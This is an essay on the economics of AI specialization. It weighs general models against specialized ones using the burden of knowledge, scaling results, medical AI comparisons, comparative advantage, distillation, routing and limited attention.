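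*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) explains that as knowledge grows, each generation of innovators may have more to learn before it can add anything. Innovators can study for longer or learn a narrower field, but both responses reduce what one person can do, and people have to rely more on teams. The growth of knowledge can therefore slow down as more of it accumulates.

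*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports from Jones's line of work that the age at which inventors first obtained a patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade in the late twentieth century, and that inventors also specialized more narrowly and worked in larger teams. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that great innovators also started later and did not make up for it by being more productive after early middle age. The delay was closely related to the age at which they finished their doctorates, which suggests that the extra years went into education.

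Teams have kept growing since then. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) examined 47,959 scientific articles from six fields. From 2010 to 2022, the number of authors per paper rose by an estimated 37%. In engineering, the average went from 2.3 authors in the early 2010s to 4.0 in 2023–2025. Papers also covered a slightly narrower range of topics, although they cited sources from at least as wide a range as before. But individual scientists did not clearly become narrower, since the range of topics in established authors' earlier publications hardly changed between 2010–2014 and 2019–2022. The study therefore supports Jones's claim about teamwork better than his claim about narrowing expertise, though a decade may be too short to detect that narrowing.

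Capable AI models, available since late 2022, might have made it easier for one scientist to work across several fields, but the evidence so far is mixed. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that the long decline in single-author papers has since stopped and partly reversed. Nee and colleagues found no systematic break from earlier trends after 2022, and no clear difference between fields that used a lot of AI before and fields that didn't. Established authors had somewhat broader publication records in 2023–2025, but part of the increase may come from people publishing more. When the comparison used each author's last ten works, the increase was about half as large and no longer statistically clear.

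These studies are all of people, and the burden works differently for AI. A longer education leaves a person fewer years to work. An AI system also has more to learn as knowledge grows, but its copies can still work as many hours as there are chips to run them. In the version of the model with copies, an increase in H raises output at every task and gives teams no advantage. Growing knowledge therefore makes AI more expensive to train, but doesn't make it better to divide the knowledge among different copies.

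Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of standard coding agents a short description of a topic or field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make correct and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and had proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth. A human researcher would normally need years of study to move from optimization to catalysis, while the agents needed a different prompt and different papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in what they have checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. Their experiment shows that general agents can work across fields, but not whether specialized agents would have done better, because the researchers didn't compare the two.

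The people who review such results may have more to learn than before. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that agents now do much of the incremental work that a well-prepared student could do, so a person has to learn more before contributing something the agents couldn't. This growth in knowledge could therefore make human researchers more specialized while the models they work with stay general.

### What has to be true for copies to stay general

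The argument for general copies depends on three assumptions, one of which is that skills can be copied whole. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, assumes that every copy has the same abilities in coding, writing and coordination, and that the firm pays only for the compute to run it. If each copy has to learn part of a skill from its own experience, specializing regains some of its benefit. Suppose, for example, that a little of the learning is still separate, so the benefit per copy is n^0.2 instead of constant. With the same coordination cost as before, the best team has two members, who each produce about 5% more than a copy working alone.

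The argument also assumes that one model can hold all the skills without getting worse at any of them. Becker and Murphy thought that limited human capacities make it increasingly hard for a person to take in more knowledge. If a model of a given size has a similar limit, a developer may have to choose between one broad model that is mediocre at some tasks and several narrow models that are each good at their own.

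Finally, a broad model must need no more compute to run than a narrow one. Knowing accounting doesn't slow a surgeon down in the operating room, but a model that knows both fields may need more weights, and each copy may have to use them for every token it produces. Suppose a narrow surgical model did equally good work with half the compute per token. A hospital could then run twice as many copies on the same chips, and it would save compute on every job, no matter how many copies shared the original training.

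## One general model or many specialized models

Before copies can share a skill, a developer has to train a model to have it. For the hospital, the developer could train one model for surgery and another for accounting, or a single model for both. The single model has to learn English, arithmetic and how to follow instructions only once. But it may be worse at each job if the two kinds of training interfere with each other.

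### Paying for common knowledge once

Drexler published his proposal for AI services in 2019, shortly before developers started to train large general models and adapt them to particular tasks. More than four years later, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler had not anticipated how much this would change. The proposal had given Barnett the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that took the least compute to automate. That may have made sense while training runs were small, but Barnett thought it far too wasteful once a useful model needed a huge training run.

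He illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose automating a task with its own model costs $1 trillion. A developer could instead spend $999 billion once on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but each further task costs $1 trillion with separate models and only $1 billion with the general one.

| Number of tasks | Separate models | One general model, adapted to each task |
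|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The adaptation step is fine-tuning, so Barnett's argument is still compatible with specialization at the level of weights. It only suggests that training narrow models from scratch is uneconomical, because a developer can fine-tune a general model into a narrow one for a thousandth of the price.

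In this example, developers building separate models would automate one task at a time, as each became worth $1 trillion. With a general model, they could automate almost nothing until somebody had spent the $999 billion, but soon afterwards they could automate almost any task worth more than $1 billion. Barnett therefore expected one big jump in automation instead of decades of gradual change, although he noted that the jump would be less abrupt because models become more general by degrees. He also expected that only a few companies would be able to afford the best general models, so most AI systems would be derived from a handful of them. Specialized versions would still exist, mainly because smaller models are cheaper to run.

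The argument doesn't depend much on the price of the general model. Even if it cost $10 trillion, it would be cheaper than separate specialized models from the eleventh task on. But adapting it has to stay cheap for nearly every task, which depends on how much of what the model has already learned is useful for the next one.

### Transfer, interference and capacity

Training changes a model's weights a little after each batch of examples. Transfer occurs when a change that helps with one task also helps with another. For example, a model that learns to read tables in company accounts may get better at reading tables of laboratory results. Interference occurs when two tasks push the same weights in different directions, so that learning one partly undoes what the model learned from the other. A model's capacity is also limited, because a fixed number of weights can store only so much, so learning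 one task may leave less room for another.

Statistics gives one reason to expect that learning many things together helps. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* discusses Stein's paradox, which concerns estimating three or more separate quantities from noisy data. A method that uses all the data together can always achieve a lower total expected error than the standard method of estimating each quantity from its own data, even if the quantities are unrelated. This result concerns information and leaves out the extra compute that a general method may need.

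In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured transfer, interference and capacity for human languages in 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion weights. To test a pair of languages, they compared a model trained on 42 billion tokens of one language with a bilingual model trained on equal parts of both, and counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to do as well in that language. If the added language makes no difference, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, because only half of them are in the language being tested. A lower number means transfer and a higher one means interference.

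Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian. But interference was common in models of this size (2 billion weights). On a scale where zero means no effect and negative scores mean interference, the average was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. One language could also help another without being helped in return.

Longpre and colleagues then looked at what happens as a developer adds more languages. They fitted the formula

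L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

where L is the model's error in predicting text in a given language, K is the number of languages, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens per language. The other symbols are constants. They estimated φ at 0.11, which means that more languages need more capacity, and ψ at −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less data when the model learns others too.

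To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as many training tokens. Training compute is proportional to weights times tokens, so it rises to about 3.8 times the original. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would need 4 times the original compute. One model therefore takes slightly less compute to train, but because it has 40% more weights, it uses about 40% more compute per token when it runs. The exact numbers may not carry over to other skills, since surgery and accounting might share more or less than Hindi and Swedish do.

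### Drexler's hundred small models

Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, argues that it is impractical to put all knowledge into one model. Training compute grows with the number of weights times the number of training tokens, and developers who want the best result for their money increase both in proportion. Cost therefore grows with the square of model size:

C ∝ N · D ∝ N²

A model with 500 billion weights costs a hundred times as much to train as one with 50 billion. For the same budget, a developer could train a hundred of the smaller models, which together would have ten times as many weights as the large one. Drexler thinks having many specialized models matches the structure of knowledge, which has a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialized fields. Large general models would then mostly coordinate the specialized models, which would do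 the detailed work.

However, each small model needs the core too. Suppose that 40 billion of its 50 billion weights repeat the same common knowledge, which leaves 10 billion for its own field. The distinct content of all hundred models is then

40 + 100 × 10 = 1,040 billion weights

or about twice as much as the large model holds, not ten times. If the core took up a little more than 45 billion weights, the hundred models would hold no more than the large one. This is a crude test, because real models don't keep common and specialized knowledge in separate weights, but it shows how quickly the advantage shrinks when specialists have to know a lot of the same things.

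A developer could do better with fewer, larger specialists. If k models each repeat a core of 40 billion weights, the same budget gives 40 + k · (500/√k − 40) billion weights of distinct content. This is highest at about 39 models of 80 billion weights each. Even though each model repeats the core, together they could hold about 1,600 billion distinct weights, about three times as many as the single model.

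The compute needed to train a single model also probably does not grow with the square of the number of subjects it covers. If four times as many subjects required four times as many weights and tokens, training would take 16 times the compute. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, covering four times as many languages took only 3.8 times the compute, mainly because the model needed so few extra weights. Their models were small and the subjects were all languages, but they measured the effect of adding breadth, while Drexler infers it from how developers usually scale up a model.

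The small models also need more data in total. Each trains on a tenth as many tokens as the large model, so the hundred together train on ten times as many. They can share general text, but somebody has to find and check the rest. Drexler acknowledges this and says this work takes expertise found in places like hospitals and universities, not in AI companies. He thinks AI companies have built general models partly because they had more money than time and expertise. He expects AI assistants to remove this obstacle, for example by helping cardiologists build a cardiology model. That may well happen, but the same assistants could also help a large developer collect cardiology data for its general model.

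Fine-tuning avoids much of the repeated cost, as Drexler also notes. If all hundred specialists start from the same base model, their developers pay for the core once, which is very close to Barnett's proposal. Barnett and Drexler then disagree mainly about size, since Barnett's example starts from a very capable general model and Drexler's specialists are small.

The advantage of starting from a general model eventually runs out. Longpre and colleagues compared models of 2 billion weights that learned a single language, either from scratch or by fine-tuning a multilingual model. Fine-tuning gave better results with fewer than about 144 billion tokens of further training, and starting from scratch gave better results above 283 billion, with the crossover point depending on the language. Doubling the model's size roughly triples the compute needed before starting from scratch is better. A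 language like French has enough text to reach that point, but a field like hospital accounting may never have enough.

### Four experts against one model

Splitting training among several models can make the results better or worse, depending on how the developer splits it. Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, used six collections of images, including aerial photographs, driving scenes, faces and flowers. A model received 30% of each image and predicted the content of the rest. The score was the share of hidden patches for which the correct patch was among the five closest matches to the prediction.

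The researchers compared a single model with groups of four models. All started from the same pretrained model, and the single model used as much fine-tuning data as each group used in total.

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| One model trained on all images | 0.653 |
| Four models, images divided at random | 0.642 |
| Four models, images grouped by similarity | 0.678 |
| Four models, with a trained router that assigns images | 0.678 |

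The random split did worse than the single model because each of its four models saw only a quarter of the images and didn't become better at any particular kind. Even choosing the best of the four for every image raised the score to only 0.650. When each model got images that were similar to each other, it still saw only about a quarter of the data, but it gained more from concentrating on one kind of image than it lost from seeing fewer images.

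The specialists did poorly outside their specialties. The worst of the four on each image scored only about 0.53, so sending an image to the wrong model could lower the score far more than sending it to the right one raised it. If every misrouted image went to the worst model, the router would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the single model. This was achievable here, since in versions where each model had its own router, the routers agreed on the best model for about 98% of images. But six visibly different kinds of image are easy to route, and a request about both a patient's treatment and the bill would be harder to assign.

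To make the models specialize, Davtyan and colleagues also included a small penalty for sending too much of the work to the same model. When they removed it from one of the decentralized versions, the routers soon sent nearly everything to a single model, which became a generalist and performed best of the group on 90% of images. These models had only 43 million weights each, so limited capacity may have mattered more than it would in larger models. In the language experiments, adding languages reduced performance less in larger models.

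### General and medical models

Researchers have often compared general and specialized AI in medicine, and general models have improved a lot relative to specialized ones. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with 345 million weights beat much larger general models given only instructions and a few examples. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 2 to 10% of doctors' questions. OpenEvidence, which answers from the medical literature, did so for 24%, and ChatRWD, which runs new studies on request, did so for 58%.

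By 2026, general models were ahead in several comparisons. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York medical center, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The study compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On medical licensing questions, Google's Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, while the clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

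Reviewers of the study objected that the general models' training data may have included the benchmark answers, so the researchers added 100 real questions from physicians. Three physicians from a group of twelve graded each answer without knowing which system wrote it, and the general models again scored higher. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, another blinded comparison, clinicians ranked ChatGPT-5 Thinking above OpenEvidence and a second medical tool in 96.4% of their ratings.

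Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. They matched the questions to each physician's specialty. Their main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

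OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted responded in full. But physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, by a smaller margin, and it even won on questions from HealthBench, where it had done badly in the NYU study. Feng and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the studies used different questions, graders and scoring methods. For instance, the NYU questions came from doctors who were using ChatGPT, and doctors may ask different kinds of questions when they use different tools.

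Both studies compare finished products, so they don't isolate the effect of specialized weights. OpenEvidence's largest lead was in source quality, at 38.8 points. A general model with better access to medical literature might close that gap through context-level specialization alone.

Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from is a better test of fine-tuning. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that medical training raised the scores of two small models by about 17% and 20%, but Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the best average score in the comparison. In *Medmarks* (2026), medical fine-tuning helped on most datasets, but one medical model still scored slightly below a newer general model on one of two sets of tests. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests how well models assess scientific articles, found a significant difference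 between the medical and general models in only one pair.

Fine-tuning therefore often makes a given model better at medicine, but switching to a newer general model can help as much or more. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that comparisons between unrelated models can't show that medical training is useless, because the models also differ in age and scale. It adds that narrow training can make a model lose some of its general abilities.

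Fine-tuning is most clearly useful when a job follows local rules. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with only 0.1 billion weights that sorted one hospital's patient requests better than a general model and a medical model, each with about 7 billion. The comparison is lopsided because only the small model had trained on the hospital's own categories, but it does show that a hospital can cheaply get a useful specialist for a narrow job.

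### Coding, mathematics and the sciences

Drexler mentions two strong specialized models, a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights and a chemistry model, ether0, with 24 billion. He describes the coding model as much stronger than the general Qwen3-8B, but it is also four times as large, so specialization may not explain the difference. Coding skill can also carry over to other work. Gusev and Bernal Neira, for example, used standard coding agents for research in several sciences.

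General models now do mathematical work that might seem to need a specialized model. For example, GPT-6 Astra made the Navier–Stokes proof checkable by computer. This shows that a general model can be good enough for the job, but not that a specialized model of the same size would have done worse.

Specialized models have had a clearer lead where the input or output isn't text. AlphaFold's developers designed both the model and its training to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. By Drexler's count in 2025, the strongest models for vision and speech recognition had up to about 2 billion weights, and those for robot control up to about 0.1 billion, while the largest general models had hundreds of billions or more. Knowing history or law probably doesn't help much with moving a robot's arm, so there is less to gain from using one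 model for both. A robot also has to react quickly, which favors a small model.

General models can use such specialists as tools. Drexler gives the example of Biomni, a research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that general language models and specialist models together did better on three clinical tasks than either did alone.

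### The argument for specialized AI

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to aim for general intelligence. They propose aiming instead for an AI that can learn to outperform humans at anything humans do, and can also learn to do useful things that humans can't. They would measure progress by how fast it learns new tasks. They expect such systems to specialize, because resources are limited and tasks can interfere with each other. For example, they doubt that a single AI would be the best at both predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry.

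One argument for specialized models relies partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. But most of those problems have no learnable pattern. The tasks people want done have a lot in common, such as language, arithmetic and the same physical world, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide whether to put surgery and accounting into one model.

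Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied similarly when Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, called the idea of general intelligence nonsense. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He defined a general system as one that could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real systems never have enough of these, and that humans can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. That is true, but a model with a similarly narrow range could still do most of the jobs in a hospital.

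The paper also allows for a general model. It recommends broad training on unlabeled data to acquire generic knowledge, which would help a system learn new tasks quickly. It also counts a model that sends different inputs to different parts of its weights as a form of specialization. A company could build one such model, sell it for every purpose and still be consistent with much of the paper's argument.

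*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* focuses more on safety and control than on performance. It defines a system as specialized if outside users can ask it to do only a few things, however complicated it is inside. It also points out that some of the usual objections to specialization don't apply to AI. Doing the same small task all day can make a person bored and ill, but according to the paper there is no reason to worry about that in an algorithm.

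Much of their case for specialized models comes from software engineering. When a system has separate parts with clear purposes, engineers can test each part separately and give it access only to what it needs. If one part fails or an attacker takes it over, the damage is limited. A hospital can get part of this benefit from a general model by restricting what each copy may access and which requests it accepts, since the definition concerns what users can ask for, not the weights.

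But the authors also argue that the weights themselves are a risk. Larger models are harder to protect against leaks of private data and against people who plant harmful examples in the training data. A general model also learns from so many kinds of sources that harmful examples are hard to spot. Restricting a copy's access doesn't remove what it learned from harmful examples. A small bookkeeping model trained from scratch on checked accounting records would never have seen most of those sources. Fine-tuning a general model for bookkeeping is the cheapest way to specialize, but it gives up part of this protection because the new model would inherit what the general model had learned.

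## Comparative advantage when computing power is scarce

Among people, the best worker at a task is often not the one who should do it. A surgeon who is also the fastest bookkeeper in the hospital should still spend the day operating, because every hour spent on the books is an hour not spent in surgery. The surgeon has an absolute advantage in both jobs, meaning that the surgeon does both better, but the accountant has the comparative advantage in bookkeeping. Computing power is scarce, as the surgeon's time is, so the same reasoning might leave work for specialized models even if one general model were better than all of them at both surgery and accounting.

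### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The standard example of comparative advantage comes from David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). It compares how many men England and Portugal would each need to make a fixed amount of cloth in a year, and how many to make a fixed amount of wine.

| | Men needed for the cloth | Men needed for the wine | Cloth given up for a load of wine |
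|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 1.20 loads |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 0.89 loads |

Portugal needs fewer men than England to make either cloth or wine, but both countries still gain from trade. If each country makes one load of each good, they need 390 men in total. If England makes two loads of cloth and Portugal makes two loads of wine, they need only 360. They can then swap a load of cloth for a load of wine and have the same goods as before, with 20 Englishmen and 10 Portuguese free to do something else.

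Morales Meoqui (2023) argues that economists have misread this passage since the nineteenth century. On this reading, Ricardo only wanted to show that the amount of labor in two goods doesn't determine their relative value when they come from different countries, and Portugal wasn't more productive. The arithmetic works whatever Ricardo meant, and both readings depend on capital not moving easily between countries.

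Ricardo also considered what would happen if England's capital and labor could move to Portugal. It would then be better for English capitalists, and for consumers in both countries, to make all the cloth and wine there. If the English workers became as productive as the Portuguese, all four loads would take 340 men, 20 fewer than with trade.

### Copies, philosophers and porters

Identical copies gain nothing from trading tasks. Suppose each copy can do either 10 hard tasks or 100 easy ones in an hour on one GPU. Either copy gives up 10 easy tasks to do a hard one. If two copies each split an hour equally between hard and easy tasks, they complete 10 hard tasks and 100 easy ones in total. The total is the same if one copy does only hard tasks and the other only easy ones.

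In the second chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith wrote that a philosopher and a street porter, too, are perhaps very much alike until they are six or eight years old, and that their talents diverge after they go into different occupations. He thought a mastiff differs from a greyhound far more by nature than a philosopher does from a porter, but that the dogs get no benefit from each other's talents because they can't trade.

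Smith probably took this too far. His editor notes that he partly ignored and partly denied that dividing labor lets people do work that suits their age, size or strength. But Becker and Murphy largely agree with him. They accept that people have inborn differences but have no doubt that acquired differences matter far more. If so, most comparative advantage among people comes from learning separately, which copies of one model don't have to do. It takes the least computing power to ask about a patient if the copy has already read the patient's file, but any other copy could read the file too.

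### When one model's hours can become another's

Different models do have different opportunity costs. Take three made-up models:

| Model | Hard tasks per GPU-hour | Easy tasks per GPU-hour | Easy tasks given up per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 90 | 18 |
| C | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A is better than B at everything. Suppose that each has 100 GPU-hours that the other can't use, and that the hospital needs 1,000 hard tasks done. A should spend all its hours on the hard tasks so that B can do 9,000 easy ones. If B did half of the hard tasks instead, that would take all its hours, and A could do only 5,000 easy tasks in its remaining 50 hours. So B should get the easy tasks even though A is better at them, just as the accountant should keep the books.

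But a GPU that runs B can usually run A instead. The hospital can then use all 200 hours for A and complete 1,000 hard tasks and 10,000 easy ones. That is 1,000 more easy tasks than with B, so B gets no work. A hospital can't do this with its staff, because it can't turn an hour of the accountant's time into an hour of the surgeon's.

If the hospital instead uses 100 GPU-hours for A and 100 for C, it gets the same 1,000 hard tasks and 100,000 easy ones. C gets the easy tasks because it does more of them per GPU-hour than any other model, regardless of how bad it is at hard tasks. If an improved version of C could do 20 hard tasks per GPU-hour, the hospital would use it for those too and have no use for A. When the same compute can run any of the models, each task should go to the model that does it with the least compute, so only absolute advantage per GPU-hour matters.

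Comparative advantage works differently for people than for AI partly because people's wages can vary. An accountant who is slower than a surgeon at everything can still find work by accepting lower pay. But if AI models A and B need the same chip, an hour of B costs as much as an hour of A, so B can't make up for being worse by being cheaper.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, has both kinds of worker in one model of an economy where AI can do all valuable work. The total amount done of each kind of work ω is

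X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L(ω) is the human labor, Q(ω) is the compute used for that work, and α(ω) is the compute needed to replace one unit of labor. As Restrepo's presentation of *We Won't Be Missed* sets it out, people with a particular skill can do only the work that matches it, so there is a separate limit on labor for each skill. Compute has only one limit, because operators can use it for anything.

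In this economy, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute that could do the same work. If one GPU-hour could replace an accountant's day of work, the accountant's daily pay would end up equal to the value of what that GPU-hour could produce elsewhere. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* similarly argues that people could keep well-paid jobs alongside much better AI if something limits the amount of AI but not the number of people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on energy for data centers. Comparative advantage can therefore keep a human accountant employed when a better AI is available, but it doesn't keep an inferior AI model in use.

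### Where compute is harder to convert

Some models are too large for some chips. At two bytes per weight, the largest version of Llama 3.1 takes up 810 gigabytes, far more memory than a single GPU has, while a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. If the hospital already owns a small server with room for B but not for A, it can't use that server's hours to run A, so B should do easy tasks there, for the same reason that England should make cloth.

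Even a chip that can run either model needs time to load a different set of weights. If all the chips running A are busy and one running B is free, it may be better to give B an urgent request than to wait for A. A model's own response time also matters. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with similar accuracy and cost on one test, and estimated that one took 262 seconds to respond and the other 32.

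A model also needs enough work to keep its chips busy. If the hospital reserves a GPU for C but has easy tasks for it only 5% of the time, C does 50 tasks per reserved hour. A would do 100 tasks per hour on a GPU that is always in use, so the hospital would do better without C.

Finally, C has to be accurate enough. An easy task takes A a hundredth of a GPU-hour and C a thousandth, so if a GPU-hour costs $3, C saves 2.7 cents per task. Suppose an undetected billing error costs the hospital $100. C is then worth using only if it makes less than one additional error in about 3,700 tasks. But if a free check catches every error and A redoes the failed tasks, C can fail almost 90% of the time and still save money. Small models are therefore most useful where mistakes cost little or are easy to catch.

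### Babbage's principle

The argument for C resembles one that the mathematician Charles Babbage added to Smith's three. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, Babbage argues that an employer who divides up the work can buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs. A man who can earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles shouldn't spend part of the day turning a wheel, which someone else will do for sixpence.

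Charles Babbage calculated how much English pin-makers saved by dividing the work. A pound of pins took about 7.7 hours of labor, which cost just under 13 pence. The worst-paid boy earned 4.5 pence a day, and the man who coated the pins with tin earned 72. More than half of the time went into fixing the heads, which women did for 15 pence a day. If the tinner had done every step himself at the same speed, the labor would have cost about 46 pence, or 3.6 times as much.

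Babbage also applied the principle to mental work. In revolutionary France, five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas for a huge set of mathematical tables, seven or eight people turned the formulas into numbers to work from, and sixty to eighty others did the additions and subtractions. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, but they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

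None of these savings depend on workers getting better with practice, so copying doesn't remove them. A large model uses about as much compute per token to add up a bill as to plan an operation, and a small model that can add up the bill uses less. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a single provider's most expensive model may cost 10 to 100 times as much as its cheapest, although users often can't tell their answers apart on the easy and moderate requests that make up most traffic. Most companies still send every request to one model.

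However, Babbage's principle divides work by difficulty, so one small general model could do the easy work of every department in the hospital. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler says smaller, specialized models can do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar. But the specialists in his example are 10 to 100 times smaller than the general model, which would explain the whole gain. Specializing in a subject saves compute only if it lets a developer shrink the model without making it worse. It sometimes does, as with the tiny model that sorted one hospital's patient requests better than models about 70 times its size.

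A large model can also save some compute on its own by writing fewer tokens when a question is easy, and some large models use only part of their weights for each token.

### Distillation

Developers often make small models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. A developer collects requests typical of the job and has the large model answer them. The developer then removes answers that are wrong or badly written and trains the small model to produce the rest. A developer with access to the large model's internal probabilities can also train the small model to match those. The small model learns more from the probabilities than from the finished answer because they include how likely the alternatives were. The developer then tests the small model on new requests to see which it can handle.

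In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its large model R1, to train several smaller models. One of these had 7 billion weights, while R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion for each token. The small model therefore needed about a fifth of the arithmetic per token. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 92.8% and R1 scored 97.3%. On a harder mathematics competition, it scored 55.5% and R1 scored 79.8%. Because the small model was nearly as good on the easier problems, an operator would want to send it those.

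### Routing

To use models of different sizes, an operator needs a router to decide which model gets each request. Typically, the router converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its content. From these and from past results, it estimates how well each model would answer and what the answer would cost. It can then choose the model with the highest value of

q − λ · c

where q is the expected quality, c is the cost, and λ is how much quality the operator will give up to save a dollar. In another design, called a cascade, the cheapest model answers first, and the request goes to a larger model only if the answer fails a check.

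If 80% of requests are easy and a perfect router sends them to a small model that answers them for a tenth of the large model's price, the total cost falls by 72%, provided that all requests are equally long. If the small model costs only a hundredth as much, the total falls by 79%. Making the small model even cheaper hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining cost comes from the hard requests.

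Real routers save less, because they have to choose a model before they know how well each one will answer the request. Li and colleagues tested routers on 13 leading models from 2025. The best router matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model, for up to 31.7% less money. When cost didn't matter, it was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5. Several other routers did no better than using GPT-5 for everything, and one commercial router was 24.7% less accurate, though it chose from a different set of models. Everyday requests may allow larger savings, since the researchers left out tests that were too easy to show differences between the models.

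They also tested routers on 20 small models of about the same size, where the only reason to choose one over another was that it might answer better. Different models led in mathematics, coding and logic, so specialization by subject did help at this size. The best routers did about as well as a rule that sent each set of tests to the model that was best at it overall, which suggests that the routers mostly recognized the subject. They were much worse at finding a rare correct answer. When no more than three models got a question right, two of the best routers chose one of those models less than a quarter of the time.

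Routers can also waste money by sending questions to stronger models than necessary. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) found in *When LLM Routers Overpay* that as the budget increased, several routers sent almost every question to GPT-4, the strongest of 11 older models. A perfect router would have used it for fewer than 20% of the questions.

Lai and colleagues traced this to the scores that the routers gave to the models. Part of each score reflects how good a model is on average, and part reflects how well it suits the question. In three common types of router, the first part strongly favored the expensive model, while the second part favored it only 46 to 49% of the time. The routers scored GPT-4 highly for its overall quality but failed to identify the questions that didn't need it. The researchers trained their own router to choose the cheaper model whenever two were about equally good, which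 cut costs without losing much quality.

### Cheaper models and growing demand

If every model becomes ten times cheaper to run, C still does easy tasks for a tenth of what A costs, but it saves only 0.27 cents per task instead of 2.7. The cost of distilling, testing and routing probably falls more slowly, because people do some of that work. Suppose maintaining C costs the hospital $20,000 a year. To cover that cost, the hospital needs about 740,000 easy tasks a year before the price drop and 7.4 million after it. Unless its use of AI grows tenfold, the hospital may do better to send everything to A.

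A large provider, by contrast, can spread the cost of a small model over millions of customers. It can also use the compute it saves to serve more customers or let the large model work longer on hard requests. As long as such uses remain, compute stays scarce even if each answer gets very cheap. In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows in proportion to compute and labor, so additional compute doesn't become less useful as the supply grows. This is a theoretical result about an economy where AI can do everything, but it shows that compute can still be worth saving when it is abundant.

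Better general models threaten any particular small model more than cheaper chips do. Suppose a developer releases a general model that does easy tasks as well as C and completes 1,100 of them per GPU-hour, only 10% more than C. Operators with convertible compute should then move all of C's work to the new model, unless switching costs more than it saves. Whoever pays to develop C therefore has to earn the money back before such a model comes out.

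## Limited attention and limited context

A surgeon who had also mastered accounting, pharmacy and nursing still couldn't run a hospital alone. During a long operation, test results would pile up unread and nobody would answer the phone. Limited attention is a reason to divide work no matter how hard the skills are to learn, so it still applies when copies share everything one model has learned.

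The economist Herbert Simon made limited attention central to the study of organizations. He argued that people have bounded rationality, meaning that they try to decide sensibly but have limited time, information and ability to calculate. In a 1971 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015), he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The more information a worker receives, the less attention they have for each piece of it. Simon concluded that a new department reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on.

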